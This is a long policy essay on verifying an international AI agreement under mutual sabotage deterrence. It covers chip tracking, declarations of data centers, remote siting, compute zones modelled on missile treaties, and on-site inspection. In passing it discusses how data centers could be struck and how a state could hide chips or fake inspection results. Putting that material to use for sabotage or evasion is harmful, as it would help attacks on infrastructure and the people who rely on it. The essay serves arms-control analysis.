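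A state could extract a chip's key and use another device near the server to sign replies while the real chip works somewhere else. Nvidia's H100 holds such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the chip could protect it from a capable intelligence service, and they expected more secure chips to take at least two years. A separate secure processor, sealed in one enclosure with an existing chip, might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. But inspectors would need access to the chips to install it, so governments would first have to find them by ordinary means. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, and their best estimate was still two to five more years.

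Chip tracking works much better for chips not yet made than for existing ones. It would also weaken if a state built a secret chip factory, though Scher and Thiergart think the narrow supply chain could prevent that for some years. They would both track chips and search for data centers, but accept that searching may be enough if only sites with more than about 50,000 chips matter. Finding those sites covers most of what a standoff requires, so the main reasons for a full chip registry are limits and pooled sites.

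### Why a state might refuse

A thorough register would also help someone plan an attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this problem explains much of why states have seldom agreed to limit their weapons. They reason that fear of secret cheating is not a sufficient explanation, because an honest state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors go anywhere. In their model, if such openness did not harm a state, the two sides could always find a deal, however tempting cheating was.

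In the model, one state might arm and another watches it. The watcher detects an attempt to arm in a given period with probability τ. Closer monitoring raises τ, and a deal requires τ to be at least τ₁, the level at which the first state expects to lose more from cheating than it gains. But the watcher also learns things from closer monitoring that would help it in a war or an arms race. If τ exceeds τ₂, the watcher would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. A deal that depends on cooperative monitoring is therefore possible only if τ₁ ≤ τ₂.

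The minimum amount of inspection needed is higher when a weapon is small, quick to build or hard to tell from civilian goods, because inspectors have to look in more places to reach the same confidence. The maximum a state will accept falls when it keeps other secrets close to the weapon, because the same inspections expose those too.

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the Gulf War. To confirm that Iraq had given up its weapons programs, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that had hidden those programs. The same office protected him from assassination. Washington was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed the inspectors although it had suspended its programs by 1996, and American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

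A state may also have reason to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, since a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the dockyard, but they reached no agreement on armies and air forces. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would show how small its stocks of war material had become. A state that is behind in AI might likewise not want its chips counted.

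For AI, the minimum is fairly high because the same chips can do both harmless and dangerous work. The maximum varies from site to site. A commercial data center may contain trade secrets but few military ones, unless the owner also rents part of it to an intelligence agency. Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities for roughly this reason, and MIRI's draft calls for states to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers. A low threshold makes the problem worse because inspectors have to visit more places and look for smaller things.

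### Coordinates and floor plans

The usual reply is that large data centers are already visible from space, so a state gives nothing away by listing them. This is mostly right for coordinates, and listing them would help a saboteur little. Scher and colleagues note that many of the largest sites already appear in public reports.

The reply fails for smaller sites, which a rival may first learn about from the declaration, and for anything inside the buildings. A floor plan shows which hall holds the chips, where the cooling water enters and which transformers have no spare. A hacker can use a list of network equipment to work out which flaws to look for. The conflicting estimates for Abilene suggest that satellite pictures leave much uncertain.

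Supporters of MAIM might count this exposure as an advantage, but it would rarely be equal. Handing over four floor plans puts more at risk for a state with four large sites than for a state with forty. The plans would also remain useful to an enemy in a war unrelated to AI.

Declaring the largest sites is useful even if they are visible anyway. A rival that finds an unknown data center above the threshold can point out that it is missing from the list, whatever it computes. Wasil and colleagues make a similar point about trade data: a surge in chip imports becomes suspicious when it far exceeds the needs of a region's declared facilities.

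Coe and Vaynman's account of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran suggests how much detail to declare about different sites. Inspectors closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because access to the bases could have helped the United States choose targets. Coe and Vaynman think negotiators may have to accept such a gap. An AI agreement could similarly list commercial sites in detail and military ones more coarsely. A chip registry would partly cover the gap, since it could show how many chips were sold to a government without showing where each one went. Location attestation could also help, because it may reveal only a chip's general area.

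Another remedy is a third party that sees everything and reports only whether each state is complying. Coe and Vaynman think this could remove the trade-off in principle, but both sides would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that no intelligence service had penetrated it, which would be difficult after Iraq. MIRI's joint technical body would not solve the problem, since it is also meant to support the American and Chinese governments' own checks.

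In later work, Vaynman argues that uncertainty about a rival's domestic politics, such as after a change of leader, can make agreement possible. States that had expected deception then take a calculated risk on intensive verification, while those that had relied on informal understandings settle for light monitoring. If this is right, the level of detail in a declaration by the United States and China would depend partly on when they negotiated it.

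A first declaration could reasonably include the coordinates of sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, national chip totals and notice of large transfers. Floor plans and wiring diagrams could stay at the site, where inspectors could read but not copy them.

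## Building data centers away from cities

A list of data centers also shows which ones are in residential areas. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states build large AI data centers in remote areas, so that if sabotage escalated to a missile strike, no city would be caught in it. They call this city avoidance and model it on the placement of missile silos and command posts during the Cold War.

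### The missile precedent

The Minuteman missile program is a weaker precedent for remote siting than it seems. The United States put the silos in Montana, the Dakotas, Wyoming and other thinly settled states, but partly for reasons unrelated to keeping them away from cities. The earliest missiles had a shorter range than planned, and northern bases brought them closer to Soviet targets. The Air Force also wanted the silos several kilometers apart so that one warhead could not destroy two, and farmland and ranches offered that much room cheaply.

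Other nuclear forces stayed near towns. In the early 1960s, twelve Atlas missiles stood around Abilene, Texas, and Titan II missiles stood around Tucson, Wichita and Little Rock. Strategic Air Command ran the American bomber force from a base beside Omaha. The American Pacific missile submarines are based about 30 kilometers from Seattle, and the Soviet Union kept its main headquarters in and around Moscow. Both governments located nuclear forces and headquarters far from cities when that suited the weapon, but not when they needed a harbor, an airfield or a capital.

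Distance could protect civilians better from an attack on a data center than from an attack on a missile silo. Destroying a hardened silo takes a nuclear explosion close to the ground, which would spread fallout hundreds of kilometers downwind. A few drones with ordinary explosives can disable a data center without spreading fallout.

### What distance buys

If an attack endangers everyone within two kilometers of a site, the danger zone covers about 12.6 square kilometers. About 18,850 people would live there at 1,500 per square kilometer, roughly the density of a suburb, compared with about 63 at five per square kilometer, as in ranch country.

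Two kilometers is more separation than a drone that hits its target would require, since most of the damage would stay on the site. The distance makes more sense as an allowance for misses, falling debris and smoke, so it adds less protection as weapons become more accurate.

Remote siting doesn't protect the staff. If 500 people are at work during an attack, moving the data center away from a city reduces the number of people in danger from 19,350 to 563 (500 staff and 63 neighbors). This is about a 34-fold reduction, compared with about 300-fold if only neighbors are counted.

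A remote data center can still endanger a city through its power supply. The escalation ladder proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues includes strikes on the power plants that serve a data center. These plants are sometimes off site, according to the Federation of American Scientists study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. If a plant also feeds the regional grid, destroying it could cut power to hospitals and water pumps far from the data center. A remote site with its own generators avoids most of this risk, so a siting rule should probably cover the power supply as well as the building.

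### What the Gulf strikes showed

People who depend on a data center's services may live far from it. Iran's drone strikes in March 2026 knocked out two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. An availability zone is a group of data centers with its own power and cooling, so that it can fail without taking down the other zones. Several large Emirati banks and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery company, reported disruptions.

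Amazon had designed its regions to survive the loss of one zone. The zones in a region lie within 100 kilometers of each other (AP, *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters*, 2026), which is far enough apart to protect against a fire or a flood but not a drone campaign. Damage to a second zone in April took the whole Bahrain region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Amazon acknowledged on September 15 that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere, some by using backups.

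The damage therefore lasted at least six months, which suggests that a strike on a data center may not be as limited or reversible as some hope. A strike on a site that only trained AI models would harm fewer outside users, though.

There may have been other such attacks. In *AI infrastructure in the shadow of war* (title translated from Persian), the Iranian agency Mehr News relays satellite images published by the analyst Brady Africk that show roof damage and repairs at two Russian data centers linked to the internet company Yandex. The article is second-hand and partisan, so it is weaker evidence than Amazon's own account.

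The Emirati government has since rethought its largest AI project, a 5-gigawatt campus planned for 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi. Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* reports that the project will now probably become a network of sites across the country, and that officials are considering air defenses and building some of it underground. Keeping a data center away from homes does little for its safety if it is next to a military target. The project's first phase is going ahead near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*.

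Dispersing and fortifying data centers are natural responses to Iranian drones, but under MAIM, a rival superpower would see the same measures at an advanced AI project as an attempt to escape sabotage. Cost may limit these measures. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, told EnterpriseAM that data centers are "soft targets" and that hardening them is possible but expensive (*Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure*, 2026).

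### What a remote site costs

Developers mostly choose sites by how soon they can get power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. In the United States, opening a year late costs such a site about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value. Doubling the price of electricity costs less, about $441 million. Land and labor matter little because most of the money goes to computing equipment, which costs about the same everywhere. The paper cautions that the trends are more reliable than any single figure.

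Their model does not test remoteness directly, but it suggests that a siting rule would cost a developer almost nothing if a remote site could be connected to power as quickly as one near a city. If the remote site needed a new transmission line that took another year, a one-gigawatt project might lose around $5.5 billion, assuming that the loss grows with size. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster permits for projects that meet conditions such as investing in the grid. A government could add distance from cities to those conditions, and a developer would have good reason to accept, since even a three-month delay costs about $178 million.

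Signal delay is a minor problem for remote data centers. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a round trip to a data center 2,000 kilometers away takes about 20 milliseconds in the cable, which a chatbot user would not notice. Training a model at a single site does not require a quick connection to users.

China has tried moving computing inland on a large scale, though for cheap renewable power and cool air rather than to protect its cities. Its Eastern Data Western Compute program, launched in 2022, consists of eight regional hubs and ten clusters of data centers, according to *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study from an Estonian defense institute. By the end of 2024, the hubs in Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia each reported 50 or more exaFLOPS (10¹⁸ operations a second). These are official figures, and the hubs may not all count operations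 in the same way.

The program has struggled with low demand and poor network connections. In three of the western clusters, customers used only 34 to 41 percent of the racks. Renting a one-gigabit-per-second line costs about 160,000 yuan a month, which for some tasks is three quarters of the total cost. Traffic from Qingyang, in Gansu, goes west to Lanzhou before turning east. Many of the data centers store data instead of computing. A Chinese industry association also blamed a mismatch between the hardware in the west and the tasks eastern customers wanted to run. Large training runs would avoid some of these costs because they exchange less data with customers, but they would still need the right chips.

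### Where the large sites are now

Western Compute is also less remote than its name suggests. Three of its eight hubs serve the regions around Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong, and a fourth covers Chengdu and Chongqing, two of the largest cities in China. Alibaba's Zhangbei data center is about 200 kilometers from Beijing, based on the coordinates FAS gives.

Several American sites are much closer to cities. The same study's coordinates put Meta's Prometheus, in Ohio, about 25 kilometers from the center of Columbus. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, is about seven kilometers from the center of a city of roughly 125,000 people, though it may look remote on a national map. It is also about 12 kilometers from Dyess Air Force Base, which hosts bombers. xAI built Colossus in Memphis, which has more than 600,000 residents.

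Existing data centers cannot be moved, so a siting rule could apply only to new ones and would take effect slowly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that American projects take about 24 months from approval to running chips. If a rule exempted every project already approved and national capacity doubled each year, nearly all capacity added in about the first two years would be exempt, and after four years a quarter of total capacity would still be exempt.

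A remote-siting rule would burden the United States more than China. As of May 2025, almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States, where private companies choose the sites. The Chinese government already steers investment toward hubs it has chosen. A treaty could go further than a general rule and name the areas where large data centers are allowed, much as missile treaties did for launchers.

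### Does a remote site invite attack?

The main objection to building data centers away from cities is that it makes an attack easier to order, because fewer civilians would be at risk. A government that would never bomb the suburbs of Columbus might bomb a compound in the desert, perhaps because of a false alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe a hypothetical government superintelligence project in an American desert as easy to see from space and open to preemptive attack, although they offer this as a reason not to start such a project.

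The objection would be weak if a strike killed only people near the site. With the figures above, a remote site would then put fewer people in danger on average unless remoteness made an attack more than 34 times as likely. But a strike could also start a wider war. In the table, a strike near a city has a 10 percent chance of starting a war that kills 10 million people, and a strike on a remote site has a 5 percent chance. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the strike itself kills everyone within two kilometers.

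| | Site in a suburb | Remote site |
|---|---|---|
| Residents within 2 km | 18,850 | 63 |
| Staff on site | 500 | 500 |
| Expected deaths in a wider war | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Expected deaths from one strike | about 1,019,000 | about 501,000 |

With the risk of war included, remote siting does more harm than good if it makes a strike just over twice as likely. That risk far outweighs the local deaths, and would with any similar numbers. The case for remote siting therefore depends on whether a strike that kills few civilians is much less likely to bring retaliation. That seems plausible, but an attack that destroys tens of billions of dollars' worth of computers on another great power's territory might bring retaliation even if nobody died.

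Supporters of MAIM can reply from their own premises that if a state could protect its AI project by surrounding it with apartments, rivals would find it harder to threaten, and the state would have more reason to race. It would also be using its own citizens as a shield. A remote site is easier to strike, which supporters would count as an advantage because it makes the threat more believable and the state less likely to provoke a strike. This argument holds only if the threat does deter states, which RAND's analysts identified as the weak point. If states race anyway, remote siting makes it easier for their rivals to attack.

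Hendrycks and colleagues also think that physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, and they want states to improve their cyberattacks so they don't have to use missiles. If that works, remote siting will rarely matter in a conflict, but it may still be useful in peacetime. An air defense battery near Columbus could be there to protect the city, while one beside an isolated data center is almost certainly there to protect the data center. Remote siting would therefore make it easier to notice a state fortifying its AI projects.

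Building data centers away from cities seems worthwhile where it adds little cost, as long as nobody expects it to prevent an attack. It would help most where governments fear a strike made by mistake or during a war over something else, because in those cases the attacker's restraint would already have failed.

### Keeping other work off the site

What else a site hosts also matters. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck the Bahrain facility because Amazon hosted American military work there. Amazon declined to comment. According to Tom's Hardware, an Air Force contractor told reporters that the more sensitive military workloads stay in facilities inside the United States, though other contractor data may have been affected.

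The laws of war partly support such claims. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions permits attacks on an object only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. Military work can therefore make a civilian data center a lawful target, though an attacker must still weigh the harm to civilians. Mehr News' *The shadow of war over the region's AI infrastructure* (again translated from Persian) argues that a data center serving both the economy and the military has lost its civilian immunity. This claim is broad enough to cover much of the world's cloud computing.

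A rule against co-location would bar states from putting military computing or ordinary cloud services at a declared AI site. Keeping military work out would remove one reason to attack the site and let inspectors in without exposing unrelated secrets. Hosting bank and hospital systems elsewhere would keep sabotage of an AI project from cutting off their services, as happened in the Gulf.

Enforcing this would be hard. Negotiators would have to define which chips count as AI chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that American export controls already include such a definition, and suggest that states report which facilities fall outside it and let inspectors confirm the reports. But a list of chips does not show who is using them, and an AI company can serve the same model to an army and a supermarket from one building.

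Separating training from serving customers would also be expensive, because companies would lose some of their flexibility to shift chips between the two as demand changes. In China, it would mean dividing up a network that, according to Hanso, serves a city government in Gansu and a system that monitors the hygiene of noodle vendors in Changsha. Hanso suggests that the military might use the network too.

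A narrower rule that applies only to the largest training sites looks more practical. It would ban dedicated military systems at those sites, along with outside services that have no backup elsewhere. An army could still buy access to a model trained there, so a hostile government could still call the site military. But Iran could make its claim about Bahrain partly because nobody outside Amazon and its customers could check it. Inspections at declared sites would at least give other governments a way to check such claims.

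## What missile treaties did with agreed areas

Keeping data centers away from cities still lets each government put them almost anywhere else, so its rival has to search for them. The United States and the Soviet Union narrowed the search for missiles by agreeing, in three treaties between 1972 and 1991, to base certain weapons only within bounded deployment areas.

### Missile defenses in two circles

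The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 covered interceptors, their launchers and the radars that guide them. The treaty text, published by FAS as *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, allowed each side to deploy these in two areas with a radius of 150 kilometers, one centered on its capital and one containing silos for intercontinental missiles. Each area could hold at most 100 launchers and 100 interceptors. Each covered about 70,700 square kilometers, or 0.7 percent of the United States and 0.3 percent of the Soviet Union.

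The treaty also banned mobile launchers on land and all launchers at sea, in the air or in space, so observers only had to look for fixed structures, which take a long time to build. Each side had to destroy or dismantle anything it had outside the agreed areas. There were no inspections. Both sides relied on national technical means and promised not to interfere with the other's or deliberately hide anything from them.

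The main exception was for test ranges, where each side could keep up to 15 more launchers. A state could have exploited this by calling a new site a test range. FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) records that the American delegation listed the existing ranges (White Sands in New Mexico, Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific and Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan) and said that any new one would need both governments' consent. The Soviet delegation replied that the treaty was clear enough and that each side could identify the other's ranges for itself.

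Each side could build new early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory, facing outward, because such radars can also help guide interceptors. Satellites can photograph where a radar stands and which way it faces. The Soviet Union later broke this rule at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia.

In 1974 the two governments cut the number of areas to one each. Under the protocol in the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1977), the United States kept its area around the silos at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the Soviet Union kept Moscow. Either could switch to its other area once, after dismantling what it had built in the original one. It had to give notice during one of the treaty's review years, the first of which began in October 1977.

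### Missiles that travel by road

Launchers on trucks were harder to confine. The *Treaty on Elimination of Intermediate-Range and Shorter-Range Missiles* (1987), or INF Treaty, abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. It gave the two countries up to three years to destroy those with ranges above 1,000 kilometers, along with their launchers. Until it was destroyed, each of these missiles and launchers had to be in a listed deployment area, at a listed support facility such as a repair plant, or in transit between them. Neither country could add a deployment area or move a boundary.

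A transit could last up to 25 days, and notice could arrive up to 48 hours after it ended. An analyst who photographed a launcher on a highway might therefore wait up to 27 days to learn whether the trip was lawful. The notice had to list the launcher's positions during the transit, at least one for every four days, so the analyst could compare these with the photograph. A false notice was risky because the sender did not know what the other side had seen.

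The two governments also exchanged a full inventory of missiles, launchers and support equipment as of November 1, 1987, and updated it every six months. The treaty introduced cooperative displays for road-mobile missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometers, which it did not ban. Up to six times a year, either side could name one base for these missiles. Within six hours, the other side had to open the roofs of the launcher shelters there, move the missiles outside, and leave them in view until twelve hours after the request. Only the Soviet Union had such missiles at the time, and the displays let the United States check that the shelters did not also contain banned missiles.

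START I, signed in 1991, allowed long-range mobile missiles but capped the warheads on them at 1,100 for each side. Under its rules for road-mobile launchers, given in the US State Department's *START Treaty*, each launcher was based in a restricted area of at most five square kilometers, which could hold no more than ten launchers. Each restricted area lay inside a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, about the size of Mississippi. A state with 300 launchers would need at least 30 restricted areas, and 30 would cover at most 150 square kilometers in total.

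A launcher could leave its restricted area for routine movements within the deployment area. It could leave the deployment area only for a relocation, which had to end within 25 days, or for an operational dispersal, in which a state spreads out its forces, usually because it fears an attack. No more than 15 percent of the launchers, or five if that was more, could be outside restricted areas for relocation at any one time.

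START I also extended the displays. Up to seven times a year, each side could ask the other to display up to a tenth of its road-mobile launchers, all at one base. The display had to begin within 12 hours of the request and last until 18 hours after it. No base had to display launchers more than twice a year. The parties updated their inventories with notices that gave the coordinates of each deployment area affected by a change, according to the US State Department's *Notification Protocol*.

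The treaty also required factories, repair shops and depots for a type of missile to be at least 100 kilometers from where that type was deployed. If a missile was found near a base, its owner could not explain it as stock from a nearby depot.

### Why one launcher can be enough

If a treaty allows 300 mobile launchers but does not confine them to agreed areas, a photograph of a launcher on a forest road does not prove cheating, because the launcher could be one of the 300. To prove cheating, observers would have to find 301 launchers at nearly the same time, before any of them could move and be counted twice.

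Under a treaty with agreed areas, a single launcher seen outside them is enough to reveal a violation. If a cheater hid 20 extra launchers outside the areas, and observers had a 5 percent chance of photographing each one in a given month, their chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, in the first month and about 95 percent within three months. These numbers are invented, and they assume that the chance of photographing each launcher is independent of the others. A careful cheater would keep all 20 in one warehouse, which would reduce the chance to around 5 percent a month, but could not then train or exercise with them as with ordinary missiles.

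Observers still have to count the launchers inside the areas, which is much easier when the launchers are based at known sites of a few square kilometers and the owner must open the shelter roofs on request.

A single illegal launcher would hardly change the military balance, but it would matter as a sign that there might be more. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the American standard for verification has been to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. An area rule helps because finding one launcher outside the agreed areas can expose a larger violation.

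The weight of a single sighting as evidence depended on the treaty. An ABM launcher outside the agreed areas and test ranges was a violation, with almost no innocent explanation. Under the INF Treaty and START I, observers first had to check a sighting against the notices the owner had sent. START I also had a much larger exception, which let a state declare an operational dispersal at any time, with no limit on its length or the number of launchers. During a dispersal, the state could suspend inspections, displays and nearly all notices. The missiles were meant to survive an attack, so neither side would agree to keep them where the other could find them in a crisis. The INF Treaty and START I also let the owner use camouflage inside the deployment areas.

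### Compute zones

A similar treaty for AI would list compute zones, the only places where a state could have a cluster of AI chips above a set size. Any such cluster elsewhere would be a violation, whatever it was computing. Inspectors would not have to prove that it was training a forbidden model, which is the hardest thing to establish from outside.

A register of data centers makes an unlisted site a violation, but its owner can blame late paperwork and add the site. If data centers are allowed only in fixed zones, as with the INF areas, late registration cannot excuse a site outside them. Fixed zones would also make a remote-siting rule easier to enforce, because each government would have agreed in advance where new sites could go. But the ABM areas and INF bases were based on what the two sides already had. Zones drawn the same way would include Columbus and Memphis, and would make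 data centers easier to watch without moving them away from cities.

Data centers suit such a rule better than mobile missiles in one respect. They stay in place and take around two years to build, so a treaty would need no transit rules for them and a photograph would remain valid for years. They also cover little ground. If all 86 sites in Epoch AI's catalogue were as large as the 26-square-kilometer campus planned for Abu Dhabi, they would total about 2,240 square kilometers, or 3 percent of one ABM area.

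START I's operational dispersals would be a bad model for an AI agreement. A state that could suspend notices and inspections whenever it felt threatened could carry out a frontier training run during the suspension, since a run takes only weeks or months.

Displays are difficult to adapt, because opening the roof of a data center would show racks of computers but not what they were doing. A closer equivalent would be to ask the owner to idle a site for several hours while the other side watched its power use and waste heat fall, which would give a rough check on the declared size. This would be fairly cheap. At two dollars per chip-hour, idling 100,000 chips for twelve hours would cost about $2.4 million. But an owner could fake the result by leaving some chips running or switching off other equipment, so the other side would first need a good idea of the site's normal power use.

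### Where the comparison breaks down

A missile launcher can be recognized by sight, but a building full of AI chips can look much like one full of ordinary servers. Observers who find a large data center outside the zones therefore have reason to ask about it, but they would need other evidence that it contained AI chips.

START I dealt with look-alikes by requiring differences that satellites could see. Mobile launchers used for training, for example, had to look different from real ones. Negotiators could try the same with data centers, but the operator of a secret AI site would build it to look ordinary. Negotiators could instead ban all data centers outside the zones that exceed a certain power. That would solve the problem but require moving much ordinary computing into the zones.

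Chips are also easier to move than missiles. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 10,000 chips weigh around 160 tonnes and would fit into about ten ordinary trucks, which satellites could not distinguish from other traffic. Rules on movement like those in the missile treaties would therefore have to rely on serial numbers and factory records.

The location of a launcher was also good evidence of who controlled it, whereas chips in one country can run work for a customer in another. A developer could rent computing abroad, or train a model inside a zone and send a copy of its weights to a small site elsewhere for further training. START I barred each side from basing its strategic weapons outside its own territory, and the ABM Treaty did the same for missile defenses. A similar rule for AI would stop projects like the American-backed campus in Abu Dhabi.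 The alternative is to bring host countries into the treaty, as the INF Treaty did by allowing inspections in the countries where the missiles were based.

Adding countries would make the treaty harder to run. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, analyzed 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties. All ten clauses against interfering with national technical means, such as satellites, and all seven bans on concealment came from treaties between two parties. Zones that rivals monitor by satellite depend on both kinds of clause, so none of the 33 treaties is a precedent for a zone treaty with many members. The zones might still work, because a two-party treaty could add separate agreements with the few countries that host large American or Chinese sites.

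According to the same analysis, sarin has no civilian use, while a cluster of AI chips can train medical models as well as cyberweapons. Inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous instead of whether a substance is present. A zone rule avoids much of this difficulty because it concerns only where the chips are, but private ownership would still be a problem. Armies owned the missiles, so the government had caused, or was at least responsible for, any launcher outside its area. Private companies own most American data centers. If one of them built a large cluster in the wrong place, its government might not have known, so a rival would learn less about that government's intentions than it would from a misplaced launcher.

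The most serious problem is that data centers just below the threshold could lawfully sit outside the zones and still train a frontier model together. The ABM negotiators faced a similar problem, since two separate defenses might have grown into one. Keeping the centers of the defended areas 1,300 kilometers apart prevented that, because interceptors and radars have a limited reach. That distance would not prevent joint training, which can tolerate the roughly 6.5 milliseconds a signal takes to cross 1,300 kilometers of glass fiber.

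A treaty could cap the number of chips outside the zones, but more than half of the world's AI compute is outside the large sites that Epoch AI tracks. Much of it would have to move into zones, or the cap would have to be so high that the chips outside could train a frontier model. Limiting the bandwidth between sites would address the danger more directly, but it would require inspectors inside the buildings, so the treaty could no longer depend mainly on satellites.

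### Agreeing to stay exposed

The ABM Treaty is the closest precedent for MAIM's proposal that states leave their AI data centers open to sabotage. The treaty kept the defended areas too few and too far apart to protect a whole country. Each side's retaliatory missiles could therefore still get through, according to the introduction to FAS's copy of the treaty.

The negotiators also had to separate forbidden defenses from permitted ones. Ordinary air defense against bombers remained legal, so the treaty barred each side from giving air defense missiles the ability to stop strategic missiles, or testing them for that purpose. The American delegation proposed criteria that observers could check, such as whether a test target flew like a long-range missile. It also warned that it would consider adding anti-aircraft missiles around Soviet early-warning radars inconsistent with an agreement. That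 warning was unilateral, but it comes close to what a MAIM agreement would need, which is a rule against adding defenses around a named type of facility.

An AI version of the ABM Treaty could allow fences, guards and backup generators while banning bunkers and air defense batteries, which satellites can usually see being built. It could not limit protection against hacking, which satellite photographs don't show. That protection is the defense that matters most to Hendrycks and colleagues, because they expect most sabotage to be carried out through cyberattacks.

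The vulnerability is also different. Under the ABM Treaty, a state would suffer for its exposure only in a nuclear war, which it could hope to prevent by not attacking. Under MAIM, a state could lose a data center in peacetime because a rival misread what the site was doing. That is a lot to ask a government to accept, and it may be why the precedent is hard to repeat.

The end of the ABM Treaty is discouraging too. The United States withdrew in 2002, mainly because President George W. Bush's government wanted defenses against smaller states, such as North Korea, that might acquire long-range missiles. Limits on defending data centers will face the same pressure, because governments will want to protect the centers from terrorists and states like Iran.

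### How the treaties ended

The INF Treaty achieved its original goal. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and eliminated the deployment areas along with them. Inspections ended ten years later, as the treaty specified. The United States later accused Russia of developing and fielding a forbidden cruise missile, gave notice of withdrawal, and let the treaty lapse six months after that, on August 2, 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The area rules no longer existed by then, so the dispute was not a failure of those rules. They probably would not have detected a new missile during its development anyway, because a state can do that work at legitimate test sites.

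START I was in force for its full 15-year term, from December 1994 to December 2009. Its successor, New START, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and that June the United States stopped sending updates on the status and location of its missiles and launchers, according to a State Department factsheet quoted by WDEZ (2023), an American radio station. New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021, so it expired in February 2026.

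All three earlier treaties let either side leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. For missile defenses, six months was useful warning, because a nationwide system would have taken years to build. A state leaving an AI treaty would already have its chips installed and connected inside the zones, and could begin a forbidden training run the day the notice expired.

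None of these treaties is in force today, and China never joined any of them. An agreement on compute zones would require China to accept restrictions on its most valuable sites of a kind it has never accepted for its missiles.

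## Inspecting a declared site

Satellites can show that a data center stands where its owner declared it, but not how many chips it holds. Inspectors have to go inside to confirm that the declared chips are there and that no others are. They also need to make sure this stays true after they leave. Determining what the chips are computing takes other tools.

No government is publicly known to have inspected another's AI data centers. Missile and nuclear inspections, along with the proposals for AI, suggest how a visit would go.

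### From notice to report

Preparation would start well before the first visit. According to *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency*, the United States set up the agency to carry out the INF Treaty's inspections. It held mock inspections in the United States and Europe before the treaty took effect. Cloud companies would probably need such rehearsals more than missile bases did.

**Notice.** The inspecting state names a site and a time. Long notice gives the owner a chance to remove undeclared chips. Ten thousand H100s fill about 1,250 servers. If two technicians need half an hour to remove a server, 25 pairs could remove them all in about 25 hours, but with four hours' notice they could remove only about 1,600 chips.

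When inspectors arrive, the host meets them, checks their equipment and escorts them. Before the first American team began work at the Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk in July 1988, five people went ahead to survey the site and meet plant officials, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*. The inspectors worked in pairs, and Soviet escorts and interpreters attended every measurement.

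**Matching chips to the declaration.** The random check of serial numbers works better on whole servers than on single chips, since chips are removed from a site in servers of eight. At a site with 100,000 chips, checking about 300 of the 12,500 servers would give a 95 percent chance of detecting that 1,000 chips were missing. If a pair of inspectors needs ten minutes for each server, five pairs could finish in a ten-hour day. If 10,000 chips were missing, checking 29 servers would give the same chance of detection. Inspectors would have to read the labels on the hardware, because the owner's software could falsify serial numbers sent over the network.

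To find undeclared chips, inspectors count the cabinets in every hall and compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, checks buildings against their plans partly during construction, before anyone can wall off a room or bury a pipe. At a finished data center, inspectors could compare the outside dimensions with the inside ones and follow the power and cooling lines. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would fill about 313 cabinets. At three square meters per cabinet, including aisles, the cluster would need a room of more than 900 square meters. It would also need about 12 megawatts of power. A team free to walk the building should notice a cluster that large. Five hundred chips would be harder to find, because they would fit into a room the size of a small apartment.

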